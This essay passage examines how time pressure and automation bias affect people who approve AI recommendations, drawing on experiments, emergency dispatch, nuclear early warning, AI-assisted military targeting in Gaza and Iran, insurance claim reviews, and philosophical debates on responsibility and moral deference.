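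This preference weakened when participants considered using the advisers for new tasks. They refused all three advisers 12% of the time when they would be consulting one and 38% of the time when the adviser would act on their behalf. Park and colleagues measured which advisers people wanted, not whose advice they followed. Still, someone who consults an adviser for its reasons needs time to read them.

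### The missing experiment

The 2025 drone experiment by Salatino and colleagues and its follow-up appear to be the only experiments that varied both the available time and whether an AI advised on moral choices. Only the follow-up, *Split-Second Decisions*, reports whether people followed wrong advice, and the errors in that advice were obvious. No experiment seems to have tested this with advice whose errors take some thought to notice. None seems to have given some people seconds and others several minutes, or to have recorded whether people checked the advice before accepting it. There is also no comparison of factual and moral questions to show whether time pressure and moral difficulty reinforce each other.

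Such an experiment would have to be large if each person made only one decision about a bad recommendation. In the invented example from the start, time pressure raised acceptance of bad recommendations by 15 percentage points more on the moral question than on the factual one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 290 people for each combination of question and time limit, or nearly 1,200 in total. They would need far fewer if each person made many decisions, as in the Belgian researchers' experiment, but participants would then have time to settle on a policy before making most of them.

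## Where the shortage of time comes from

In these experiments, the researchers set the time limit. At work, the limit has other sources, and whether anyone could extend it depends on the source. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) call a shortage of time inherent if the situation itself sets it. Their example is a nuclear missile that will land within half an hour. They call a shortage induced if an organisation creates it, for instance by expecting people to approve recommendations as fast as a machine produces them. Their example is a list of bombing targets that grows faster than officers can study it.

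To tell the two apart, one can ask what would happen if the person deciding took another ten minutes. The shortage is inherent if a patient would bleed to death, but someone has induced it if the only result would be a longer queue. Real cases are often a mixture. The dispatcher's 20 seconds come from the position of a road junction, but the ambulance service decided how many ambulances to run that night. An army that has to hit a mobile rocket launcher within minutes may get used to deciding just as quickly about a warehouse that has stood for 20 years.

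### Nuclear early warning

A nuclear missile typically hits its target less than 30 minutes after launch. In that time, people have to notice the launch, work out whether it is real, reach the country's leader and choose a response. Nuclear powers haven't ruled out using AI to detect launches from sensor data. Supporters expect AI to make fewer mistakes and work faster, which would give leaders more time to decide.

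Amoroso and colleagues doubt that leaders would get this extra time, because somebody has to verify an alarm before anyone acts on it. Even good test results show only how often a system errs, not whether a particular alarm is false, and a response to one false alarm could start a nuclear war. Researchers trying to fool machine-learning systems have also found mistakes that no person would make, so an alarm may be false for a reason that wouldn't occur to the officer checking it. It is often unclear how such a system reached its result, so the officer may use much of the remaining time trying to find out why it raised the alarm.

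Even a superb system would need checking. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it examines the sensor data once a minute and wrongly reports an attack one time in a million. With 525,600 minutes in a year, it would raise a false alarm about every two years. If a real attack came once a century and the system never missed one, fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real.

Leaders gain time only if verification takes less time than the system saves. If analysts need ten minutes to detect a launch and the system needs one, it saves nine. Leaders then gain four minutes if verification takes five, but lose three if it takes twelve.

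This subtraction is a little unfair to AI, because officers have to verify the alarms of older systems too. Only the extra time needed to verify an AI system's alarms should count against it. The point about average accuracy applies to any radar, so it doesn't show that AI would make verification slower. Strange errors and unclear reasons are better arguments, since both would probably make verification take longer than it does now. But a system that showed officers which part of a satellite image had set off the alarm might shorten the check, as the highlighted routes did in the maze experiments. One team could also verify the alarm while another was reaching the leader. Amoroso and colleagues don't estimate any of these times and conclude only that verification may cancel the gain, which seems about right to me.

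Even this deadline is partly a choice, because the missile's flight time limits the decision only if the leader wants to respond before it lands. A country that trusts its submarines to survive an attack can wait to see whether there has been one. Its leader still has less than 30 minutes to get people into shelters, but much longer to decide whether to kill millions of people in return.

### Recognising a cardiac arrest by telephone

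Emergency calls are a civilian example of an inherent shortage of time. When someone's heart stops, the chance of survival falls with every minute without chest compressions. A dispatcher who recognises the cardiac arrest over the telephone can tell the caller how to start compressions before the ambulance arrives.

Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested software that analysed emergency calls in Copenhagen as they came in (*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest During Calls to Emergency Medical Services*). The software flagged 5,242 calls as possible cardiac arrests, and the researchers randomly decided whether the dispatcher would see each alert. Of the flagged calls, 654 were cardiac arrests, so about seven in eight were false alarms. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the real cardiac arrests with the alert and 90.5% without it,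 a difference that could easily be due to chance.

False alerts are less of a problem here than in nuclear early warning, because a dispatcher can check one in seconds by asking whether the patient is breathing normally. Acting on a false alert also does much less harm than missing a real cardiac arrest. The result may have been disappointing because the dispatchers were already good, missing fewer than one case in ten without help. A faster alarm is most useful for problems that people are slow to notice but can confirm quickly.

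### Target review in Gaza

The best-known example of an induced shortage comes from the war in Gaza that followed Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023. The magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call reported, citing anonymous sources in the Israeli military, that AI systems produced lists of potential bombing targets for officers to approve or reject.

Amoroso and colleagues draw on two of these reports. In the 2023 report, a source compared the work to a factory and complained that there was no time to look into a target in depth. Superiors judged staff by "how many targets we manage to generate". Automation had reportedly raised output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. In the 2024 report, a source who reviewed people marked by a system called Lavender described spending about 20 seconds on each before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was a man.

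The Israeli military disputes this account. In a statement the *Guardian* published in April 2024, it denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the army may attack, and said analysts must examine each target independently.

The two sides disagree about what Lavender was for, but both could be telling the truth about the quality of the review, because analysts could follow a rule to examine every target and still spend only 20 seconds on each. A few anonymous sources can't establish how common 20-second reviews were, but the military could show this by publishing its records of when officers opened and approved each target. The link between the 20-second reviews and the pressure to produce targets is also partly inferred, because the evidence for each comes from a different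 report.

If the account is accurate, the review was both too short and too narrow. According to the same reporting, Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases, including some people with only a loose connection to a militant group or none at all. Suppose it marks 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly. A reviewer who checks only that each person is a man will reject any women among the 100 and approve the rest. Giving the reviewer ten minutes would not change this unless they also checked something else. The army's expectations can therefore affect what reviewers check as well as how long they have.

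Amoroso and colleagues suggest several reasons reviewers would go along with this. The recommended target is on the screen, while the evidence against it takes effort to find. Subordinates may also copy superiors who approve quickly, or fear blame for an override that goes wrong. These explanations are plausible, but nobody has tested them on the people concerned, and experiments on anchoring and blame only partly support them.

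### Insurance claims at 1.2 seconds each

Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) described a civilian counterpart in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica. Cigna, a large US health insurer, used software to compare the diagnosis on each claim with the tests and procedures the company covers for that diagnosis. The software passed mismatches to a doctor, who could reject them in batches. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

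At that speed, 300,000 claims take 100 hours of work, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes each. An insurer can save a lot of money by working at the faster speed, and the doctor's signature still makes each rejection look like a medical judgement.

Cigna rejects this description. It says that the software is a simple sorting tool without any AI, that it helps doctors get paid faster, and that nobody goes without care because the reviews take place after treatment. If the last point is true, no patient's health depended on a quick answer, and a longer review would at worst have delayed some payments. The insurer created any hurry there was, though the reviewers may have felt no pressure and simply had no reason to open the file.

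Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023, arguing that it owed them a proper individual review. In March 2025, the judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to proceed. The judge was deciding whether the allegations would amount to a legal wrong if true, not whether they were true.

### AI-supported targeting in the Iran war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Palantir's Maven Smart System software. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Maven combines data from satellites, drones and many other sources on one map. Image-recognition software marks possible targets, and an officer can select one, compare the aircraft or missiles available and order a strike, all on the same screen.

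GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), citing the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson, reports that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models such as Anthropic's Claude, and 5,000 a day afterwards. These figures describe the system's capacity, not the number of decisions made in Iran. CSIS reports a similar fivefold increase, citing an anonymous official whom Manson quotes in her book *Project Maven*.

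US forces struck far fewer than 5,000 targets a day. According to Centcom figures in Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*, they struck 1,000 on the opening day and more than 13,000 by 9 April, an average of about 317 a day over 41 days. Officers presumably also reviewed targets they rejected or postponed, so they made more decisions than this, but nobody outside the military knows how many.

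It is also unclear how much of the pace was due to AI. CSIS calls the first day's strikes a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Manson is more cautious. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, an interview with Hendrix (2026), she says that hitting 1,000 targets in a day "doesn't have to be because of AI". But she adds that Centcom credits AI with shortening some processes from hours or days to as little as seconds.

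GZERO Media also relate Manson's story of an army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic, came round to the system and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept". GZERO Media don't say that this happened in the Iran war. The targeter wasn't necessarily careless, because someone who has seen a system get many targets right has some reason to trust it. The story is worrying because he could see little of why it had flagged each target, so he would have had trouble noticing when his trust was misplaced.

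### What "humans make decisions" leaves open

The Pentagon responds to such worries by saying that people remain in charge. Lyngaas, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, quotes Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth telling a Senate committee, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." A 2023 Pentagon directive requires that commanders and operators of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate", and the law sets no explicit limits on where in the targeting process the military may use AI.

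Hegseth's statement can be true and still give us little information, because an officer who spends 20 seconds on a target makes a decision, as does one who spends an hour. Manson makes this point in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), where she asks how short the decision was, whether that was enough time, and whether the person would doubt the machine or themselves first.

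Witnesses made similar arguments in September 2026 at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US Congress. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," Military Times reported. She said that AI had cut some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and doubted that a person supervising several systems could always spot a wrong recommendation in time. She wanted the military to test its systems under realistic time pressure and check whether operators can interrupt them.

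Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace warned the commission against treating AI as the source of every problem. He pointed out that if commanders have decided how many civilian deaths they will accept for a given military gain, the system works within a limit that people set. He wanted to know whether the Pentagon was checking the accuracy of its thousands of strikes afterwards. Without such checks, the argument over whether reviewers have enough time will lack the most useful evidence, which is how often they are wrong.

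### How much work 5,000 reviews would take

Reviewing 5,000 targets takes about 833 hours at ten minutes per target, and about 28 hours at 20 seconds per target. CSIS quotes an assessment of US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the Iraq war. If 20 people each worked one 12-hour shift and did nothing but review targets, they would have 240 hours in total, or just under three minutes for each of 5,000 targets.

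The last column of the table applies the checking model from earlier to errors that are hard to find, with τ at 240 seconds.

| Time per target | Work for 5,000 targets | People needed on 12-hour shifts | Hard errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 28 hours | 3 | 8% |
| 2 minutes 53 seconds | 240 hours | 20 | 51% |
| 10 minutes | 833 hours | 70 | 92% |

With only 1,000 targets a day, the same 20 people would have more than 14 minutes for each and would catch 97% of the errors. If 10% of the recommendations are wrong, they would miss about 3 errors a day at that volume and about 243 at 5,000 targets a day. Five times as many targets lead to roughly 90 times as many missed errors, because each target also gets a fifth of the time.

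These numbers are illustrative and leave out a lot. For example, several specialists may look at the same target, and the military may have examined many targets months before a war. But the table shows that the shortage is induced, since an army could employ 70 reviewers instead of 20, or approve fewer targets.

Software can also speed up decisions without reducing the time people spend thinking. Drew Cukor, the retired colonel who led Project Maven, told an interviewer that before such software, staff spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If software did all the collecting, the same people could analyse each target for as long as before and still get through 33 times as many. CSIS rightly argues on similar grounds that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour. But the organisation has to choose whether to use the time saved for more careful review,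 more targets or a smaller staff, and the 20-person cell suggests that the temptation to cut staff is strong.

Moral questions are a further difficulty because software doesn't speed up answering them in the same way. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, describes how, under British doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether the armed forces could lawfully carry out a strike, and a policy adviser considers whether they should. No fixed rule settles the policy adviser's question, since even a lawful strike may turn allies or local people against the side that carries it out.

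If establishing the facts about a target takes four hours and discussing whether to strike it takes 15 minutes, the discussion is 6% of the total time and nobody minds it. If software cuts the factual work to five minutes, the same discussion takes up 75% of the time and starts to look like the cause of the delay. Moral judgement can therefore come under pressure even if nobody has decided that it matters less. Summers thinks that Western armed forces can't keep their present form of oversight at such speeds and should agree now on which judgements to leave to people.

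### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The fullest account of how this happened is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), a Bloomberg investigation based on interviews with unnamed officials, some of them directly involved in the Pentagon's inquiry.

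According to these officials, the mistake began with old intelligence. The school stood on land that had belonged to a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed it as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images show that walls had separated it from the base by 2017, and a picture from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. One analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database. Maven then received the site with its outdated label and included it among the recommended targets for the first day.

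The officials said time pressure made this worse. The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming assault, which left less time to finalise targets. Staff had needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, but with Maven they did much of this work in several minutes.

The officials also said some Centcom staff relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It's unclear why they expected this. Palantir says it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

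If the officials are right, the staff took the absence of a warning as a sign that all was well, which is the kind of omission error that automation bias produces. Whether this fits the definition exactly depends on what evidence they could access. The satellite images would count if staff could open them, but the analyst's remarks probably wouldn't, because they were in an unconnected system.

The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that the available reporting doesn't establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. People approved the strike, and people had failed to update the database after the site became a school, a mistake that an army with paper files could also have made.

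It is also uncertain whether more time would have prevented it. With only the database entry, an officer would have learned only that the site was military, even after an hour. With a recent satellite image, the officer might well have noticed a playground within ten minutes. The Pentagon had also cut the staff who work on preventing civilian harm by about 90% across several teams, and Centcom's own team from ten people to one. None of them reviewed the site, partly because commanders had chosen not to involve them. According to the Los Angeles Times, it is unclear whether such a review would have raised questions. Hurry is therefore one of several suspected causes, and the published evidence doesn't show how much it contributed.

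However much the shortage of time was to blame, the planners largely created it. A school building can't move, so it would still have been there after more checking. The planners did have a military reason to hit many places at once, which was to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. But the side that strikes first also chooses the day, so it can usually finish checking its list of targets beforehand, unless waiting would lose the advantage of surprise.

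The inquiry's findings remain secret. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Centcom, promised members of Congress transparency in May. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. Officials said the Pentagon's report had been nearly complete for months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that advisers to Hegseth intended to withhold it until after the elections at the earliest, while the Pentagon said it was still investigating. Both chambers of Congress had drafted provisions to force the report's release. On 27 November, more than three weeks after the elections, ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026) reported that the Pentagon still hadn't published its conclusions.

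### When slowness costs lives

Delay can kill more people than it saves, so Minab does not show that armies should always take longer. In an invented case, a truck that looks like a rocket launcher is parked near a town. There is a 90% chance that it is a launcher, in which case it will kill one person every ten minutes until someone destroys it. There is a 10% chance that it belongs to a family of four. Another 30 minutes of checking would show which it is. The check would save an average of 0.4 lives by sparing the family if the truck is theirs, but an average of 2.7 people in the town would die during the wait. An officer who insisted on checking because it felt more responsible would be making a serious mistake. If the truck were an empty launcher in a locked shed, waiting would kill no one and the officer should check.

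Real wars include both kinds of case. Feldstein gave defence against drones and ballistic missiles as a use of AI where speed protects people. In Bateman and Manson, Manson describes how American staff used AI in 2022 to help find Russian forces in Ukraine and passed on their locations, sometimes only seconds before Ukrainian forces acted on them. Bateman, her host, argues that similar systems might one day help Taiwan hold out against a Chinese invasion. A defender who decides more slowly than the attacker may lose people whom a faster decision could have saved.

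If one army speeds up its decisions, its opponent has less time to respond and a reason to speed up as well. The shortage of time looks inherent to each army because it has to take the enemy's pace as given, but the two have induced it together. Amoroso and colleagues see the fear of falling behind as a driving force in current military planning. That fear explains why an army might be unable to slow down alone, even if everyone in it wanted to.

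Supporters of military AI also hope that better information will spare civilians. They may be right, but *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined the first uses of Maven in Somalia and found no evidence that AI had reduced harm to civilians. Those algorithms were poor, though. Manson told Hendrix that their markings flickered on and off and that analysts soon stopped using them, so the results are weak evidence of what today's systems could do.

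The same technology can also help with checking. Feldstein noted that AI can verify intelligence and detect changes in satellite images. Detection alone wasn't enough at Minab, where changes an analyst noticed in 2019 never reached the main targeting database. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. If the function had existed in February and had compared the database entry with a recent image, it might have produced a warning within seconds.

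How long a good decision takes depends heavily on what the person can see. The Lantos commission opened its hearing with the story of Nick Ellison, an American squad leader in the Iraqi city of Kirkuk in 2004, who came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. Ellison had very little time to decide, but he was close enough to make eye contact with one of them. He saw panic and ordered his soldiers to hold their fire. The men were brothers of a bridegroom and were shooting to celebrate the wedding.

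## Who is responsible for a rushed acceptance

If Ellison had ordered his soldiers to fire on the car in Kirkuk, many people would have forgiven him because he had so little time. Someone who hurriedly accepts a bad recommendation may deserve the same excuse, depending on what else they could have done and why they were short of time.

### Negligence and misplaced trust

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two forms of automation bias. In the weak form, a person follows the system without looking at available evidence against it. In the strong form, the person looks at the evidence and follows the system anyway. The dispatcher shows weak automation bias if she sends the ambulance to the woman without reading the note saying that the woman stopped breathing several minutes ago. She shows strong automation bias if she reads the note, concludes that the 60% estimate must be too high, and follows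 it anyway.

Jovchevski and colleagues regard the weak form as negligence. The dispatcher meant no harm, but her job required her to look, and looking would have been easy. They count evidence as available only if someone with her training could reach it with reasonable effort and recognise its meaning.

The strong form is a different failing, because she did look but treated the system's judgement as more authoritative than her own. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that we keep a person in charge of life-and-death decisions so that someone weighs the reasons in each case and can justify the choice. "She had stopped breathing" is a reason about the patient. "The system is usually right" is a reason about the system, and they think that kind of reason isn't enough on its own when so much is at stake. They even consider this sort of error morally more troubling than the same error by a machine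 that people had openly authorised to decide alone.

Jovchevski and colleagues' main example of strong automation bias is the pathology experiment, but the pathologists had probably forgotten their own estimates, so they are unlikely to have overruled themselves knowingly. A trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues, which Jovchevski and colleagues also describe, is better evidence. Participants used another player's record to judge whether that player would cooperate. Among those who thought this very unlikely, 6% of the control group cooperated themselves, compared with 44% of those who were advised to cooperate by a source labelled as an AI. Advice labelled as an expert's had no significant effect.

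Following a system despite contrary evidence can also be good reasoning, because the system's record is evidence about who will survive and can outweigh the note. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that it can be rational to defer when a system clearly outperforms people at something they can't check in a reasonable time. Their criticism is more convincing when the dispatcher has already concluded that the system is wrong, or when her doubt is about fairness, on which the system has no record.

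### When lack of time is an excuse

In a footnote about the target reviews in Gaza, Jovchevski and colleagues claim that if the officers had no time to verify the recommendations, the resulting wrongful deaths were due to "wrongful use or malicious misuse" of the system rather than automation bias. This moves the fault from the reviewer's thinking to how someone used the software. But they don't say who that was, and it could be the officer who approved the target or the commander who set the pace.

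According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), people are morally responsible for an outcome if they had the power to change it, knew enough about the situation, and were in control of their own actions. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) uses only two conditions, knowledge and having caused or contributed to the outcome.

Hurry mainly undermines what people know when they decide. In extreme cases it also removes their power to change anything, for example if a veto button works for only a split second. It doesn't usually remove self-control. Sterz and colleagues count it as a real decision when a worker slams the stop button because a factory robot is milliseconds away from injuring someone, so acting fast is not an excuse in itself.

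The dispatcher can send the ambulance either way, but in 20 seconds she can learn only part of what she needs to know. If the short note and the long recording of the call both contain evidence against the recommendation, she may be to blame for missing the note but not for missing the recording. If we treat the whole case as wrongful use, we overlook that lack of time can excuse one oversight and not the other.

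Lack of time to check a recommendation also doesn't automatically excuse accepting it. Suppose an official has 20 seconds to review a recommendation to stop someone's benefit. The official knows that 20 seconds is too short to find out whether it is right, and can leave the payments in place. An officer reviewing a target that can wait is in the same position. Both can decline without doing much harm, so ignorance is a poor excuse for accepting. The dispatcher has the same 20 seconds as the official but a much better excuse, because rejecting the recommendation would leave the woman to die.

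An employer can make declining risky for the reviewer. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research on NarxCare, a system that advises US doctors on prescribing. Doctors who depart from its recommendations risk being flagged as overprescribers and could lose their licences. Such a threat makes a reviewer less blameworthy for accepting the recommendation, though how much less depends on what the patient stands to lose.

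Faas and colleagues tested how responsible people feel when a system narrows their options. Their 274 participants watched videos from a self-flying delivery drone in ten emergencies and had up to seven seconds to choose what it should do. A simulated AI greyed out unsafe actions, leaving six, four, two or one. Participants left with one action chose more accurately, which is unsurprising because the AI never removed the right one. But they felt less responsible than the others, less knowledgeable, and less like a cause of the crash. People with two actions felt about as responsible as people with six.

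All participants could also reject every action on offer, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing wouldn't have saved the drone. Being able to refuse apparently did little to make people feel responsible when refusing was useless. The experiment can't show whether time pressure has the same effect, since everyone had the same seven seconds. Feelings are also a poor guide to actual responsibility. In the last emergency, the drone crashed whatever participants did, yet those with several options still felt more responsible than those with one.

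### Whether responsibility passes to whoever set the pace

Excusing the reviewer doesn't automatically make somebody else responsible. If a missile's flight time leaves a minute to decide, perhaps nobody set that limit. A manager and a reviewer can also both be responsible, because more than one person can meet Sterz and colleagues' conditions.

Suppose the manager of a benefits office requires each official to review 180 files an hour, or one every 20 seconds. The manager controls the quota, has weeks to think about it, and can work out that nobody will read the files, so the manager meets the conditions for responsibility more fully than the official does. An official who stops a benefit without reading the file is still partly responsible, because the quota didn't force anyone to accept the recommendation.

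The manager might reply that nobody could have known which claimant would lose money by mistake. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) answer a similar defence in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, which concerns AI agents that carry out long tasks without approval for each step. In their example, a research leader's email agent sends an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person. She couldn't have foreseen that particular message, but she had the chance beforehand to give the agent suitable rules and to review its work. This makes her answerable, meaning she owes an explanation and justification even if she wasn't at fault.

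Others have duties too. The company that provides the system must make it possible to oversee, and the organisation that uses it must appoint a competent person to oversee it. Baum and colleagues therefore expect several parties to be responsible, rather than no one. They also argue that a system should not be used until someone can properly oversee it.

They don't discuss people who review recommendations at a pace set by someone else, but their reasoning applies well to them. The ambulance service could predict that two critical patients would eventually need the same ambulance, even though it couldn't have predicted these two calls. It had months to prepare for this, while the dispatcher had 20 seconds, so the service owes both families an explanation of the ranking. It may have a good one, but if it says that it couldn't afford another ambulance, whoever set its budget owes them an explanation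 too.

"Wrongful use" is therefore a fair description of what an organisation does when it demands approvals faster than anyone can check them. But a reviewer who could safely have declined is still responsible for accepting.

### The case for deferring

If a system makes fewer mistakes than a hurried person, accepting its recommendations harms fewer people. Suppose there are 1,000 calls like the dispatcher's. In each, two patients need the same ambulance, and whoever has to wait dies. One patient has a 60% chance of surviving if the ambulance comes, and the other has a 40% chance. The system identifies the patient with the better chance 85% of the time, and a hurried dispatcher does so 70% of the time. About 570 patients survive if she always follows the system, compared with 540 if she always relies on her own judgement.

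Anyone who insists that the dispatcher judge for herself has to explain why that justifies losing 30 lives. The patients have little reason to want her to, since none of them knows beforehand whether her mistakes will help or hurt them. The figures are invented but plausible, because in the alien experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, people under time pressure were far more accurate with the AI's advice than without it.

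Overruling the system when something looks wrong saves lives only if she is right more than half the time she does it. If she overrules it 100 times and is right 60 times, about four more people survive than if she had always followed it. If she is right only 40 times, about four more die. Hurry makes the second result more likely because she has less time to check her suspicions.

If the system estimates survival much better than the dispatcher does, and she can't tell when it is wrong, it is hard to defend a duty to judge those estimates for herself. But then the service has no good reason to make her approve each one. Her approval doesn't make the estimate more accurate, and it gives the families the false impression that someone checked it.

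### Sparing people a tragic choice

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, gives a different reason for handing a decision over. A responsibility gap arises when a machine causes an outcome for which nobody is responsible. Most philosophers who discuss these gaps want to close them, but Danaher argues that we should sometimes welcome them because they can spare people the burden of a tragic choice.

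A choice is tragic in this sense if two moral obligations conflict and neither cancels the other. In one of Danaher's examples, which is close to the dispatcher's case, a doctor can save either a patient of 80 or a patient of 50. Danaher uses a comparison from the philosopher Bernard Williams to explain why the conflict doesn't disappear once the doctor has chosen. Someone who learns that their wedding was on a Saturday stops believing it was on a Friday, but someone who spends the summer in Aruba instead of New York may still wish they had seen New York. Moral conflicts are like the choice of where to spend the summer, so a dispatcher who has good reasons for helping the woman may still feel that she failed the man.

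People who accept responsibility for such choices risk guilt and blame for something they couldn't have put right. They can hand the choice to someone else, but then that person has the burden. Danaher assumes that a machine feels no distress, so handing the choice to one could remove the burden instead of moving it. This works only if we don't then look for a person to blame.

Tossing a coin would also spare the dispatcher. Danaher agrees that lotteries are often suitable when claims are evenly balanced, but thinks other choices involve many considerations that somebody or something should weigh.

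Another objection is that people who hand over a choice are still responsible for handing it over. Danaher replies with the example of two farmers who disagree about how to divide a field fairly and ask an arbitrator to decide. Asking was sensible, and it is separate from deciding where the boundary goes. This reply works better for the dispatcher than for her employer, because the two patients never agreed to the software as the farmers agreed to the arbitrator.

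Organisations could also call a choice tragic to avoid blame for causing it. Before they delegate anything, Danaher wants them to discuss openly whether the choice really is tragic. In the ambulance case, that discussion would have to include why only one ambulance was free. Danaher also suggests insurance funds to compensate people for unexpected harm.

Danaher's argument gives little support to the dispatcher's present arrangement. She has to approve the recommendation, so she bears the burden of the choice without having time to make it properly. Danaher warns of something similar, using Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a system in which the human user unfairly takes the blame for a machine they did not help design. The service could spare the dispatcher only by taking the decision away from her completely.

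It would also have to meet Danaher's condition that people be confident the system is reliable and engages with the moral trade-offs. A system based only on the chance of survival seems to fail this condition, because it gives no weight to the man's extra years. Danaher adds that an opaque system may sometimes be better because it hides painful trade-offs. This is hard to reconcile with the condition, since it is hard to be confident about how a system makes trade-offs that nobody can see.

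However, the dispatcher's relief doesn't require a complete responsibility gap. The service could protect her from blame and still answer to the families itself, as Baum and colleagues' account suggests it should.

### Following moral advice without understanding it

Moral deference means accepting a moral view on someone else's word, without seeing why it is right. Many philosophers find this more troubling than deference about facts. The dispatcher can accept an address from a colleague without hesitation. But if she also accepts his view that younger patients come first, and can't say why, something seems to be missing even if the view is correct.

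A common explanation is that morality requires us to understand the reasons for an act as well as perform it. Understanding also has practical uses. Suppose younger patients should come first because they have more years to lose, but the 30-year-old man has a terminal illness, according to the call notes. A dispatcher who understands the reason will see that it doesn't apply to him, while one who knows only the rule may send him the ambulance.

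Defenders of moral deference can reply that a patient cares more about getting the right decision than about whether the dispatcher understood it. If the dispatcher had good grounds to trust an adviser's moral judgement over her own hurried one, ignoring the advice would put her own moral achievement ahead of someone's life. This reply is powerful, but it depends on her having those grounds. She can look up how often the system's survival estimates were right, but not how often its rankings were fair, because people disagree about what fairness requires.

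### Losing the skill to judge

Even if deferring gives the best result today, it may leave people less able to judge later. In *The Future of Military Virtue*, Vallor (2013) argues, following Aristotle, that moral judgement is partly a skill that people acquire through practice. An honest person, for example, has learned when, how and to whom to tell the truth. Soldiers who only supervise machines, sometimes with a fraction of a second to veto an action, get little practice in deciding when to use force. Vallor calls the resulting loss moral deskilling, by analogy with machinists whose skills lost their value when factories automated.

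It is unclear who would be qualified to overrule the machine. On Vallor's account, people can judge such decisions expertly only if they have made many similar ones and learned from the results. Programmers can't get this experience from ethics textbooks, and Vallor doubts that simulations feel serious enough to provide it.

Vallor argues that good snap decisions depend on expertise that people have built up over time. This is her reply to the objection that automation takes away little real moral reflection because soldiers have always had to make snap decisions. She accepts that lower civilian casualties would count in favour of automated weapons, but thinks we should also count the loss of moral skill.

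Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, agrees that new technology can cause ethical deskilling but argues that it is more likely to do so by changing what institutions can do than by changing the character of individuals. For example, the dispatcher might keep her judgement intact while the control room gets rid of the supervisor she used to ask for advice.

In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, Vallor (2014) herself says that whether a technology deskills people is an empirical question. She allows that technology could also improve moral skills, though she doubts that markets and culture currently encourage this. Deskilling requires people to rely on the system, and Dobos and colleagues found that trainee officers largely ignored the labels on their screens.

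The dispatcher may lose little if she defers to the ranking only in rare cases like this one. A 20-second choice between two dying patients would teach her little anyway, because nobody can tell her afterwards whether she chose fairly. The danger is greater if she gets used to accepting the ranking on calls where she has time to think.

### Accurate estimates and the choice of values

The figure of 30 extra lives is the right measure of the benefit only if the aim is to save as many patients as possible. Suppose the system's estimates are perfect, and that the woman would live another 15 years if she survived and the man another 50. Sending the ambulance to the woman gives a 60% chance of saving a life, against 40% for the man. But it saves an average of 0.6 × 15 = 9 years of life, whereas sending it to the man saves 0.4 × 50 = 20. So the fact that the system is nearly always right is a good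 reason to believe its estimates, but doesn't by itself justify putting the woman first.

One could reply that a hurried dispatcher has no special insight into values either. The system at least applies the same rule to everyone, whereas with 20 dispatchers a patient's chances could depend on who answers the call. Consistency is valuable, but it gives no reason to choose one rule over another, since a system that always put the younger patient first would be just as consistent.

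The dispatcher has a better reason to follow the ranking if someone with the authority to choose a rule has chosen it. If the ambulance service openly decided, after consulting doctors and the public, to send ambulances to whoever is likeliest to survive, she has good reason to comply even if she would have preferred another rule. She is then deferring to the service's authority instead of the software's moral insight. Her deference should have limits, and she should refuse, for example, to apply a rule that ranked patients by income. Within those limits, she can follow the ranking in 20 seconds without settling a question that philosophers have disputed for centuries, and the service has to defend the rule.

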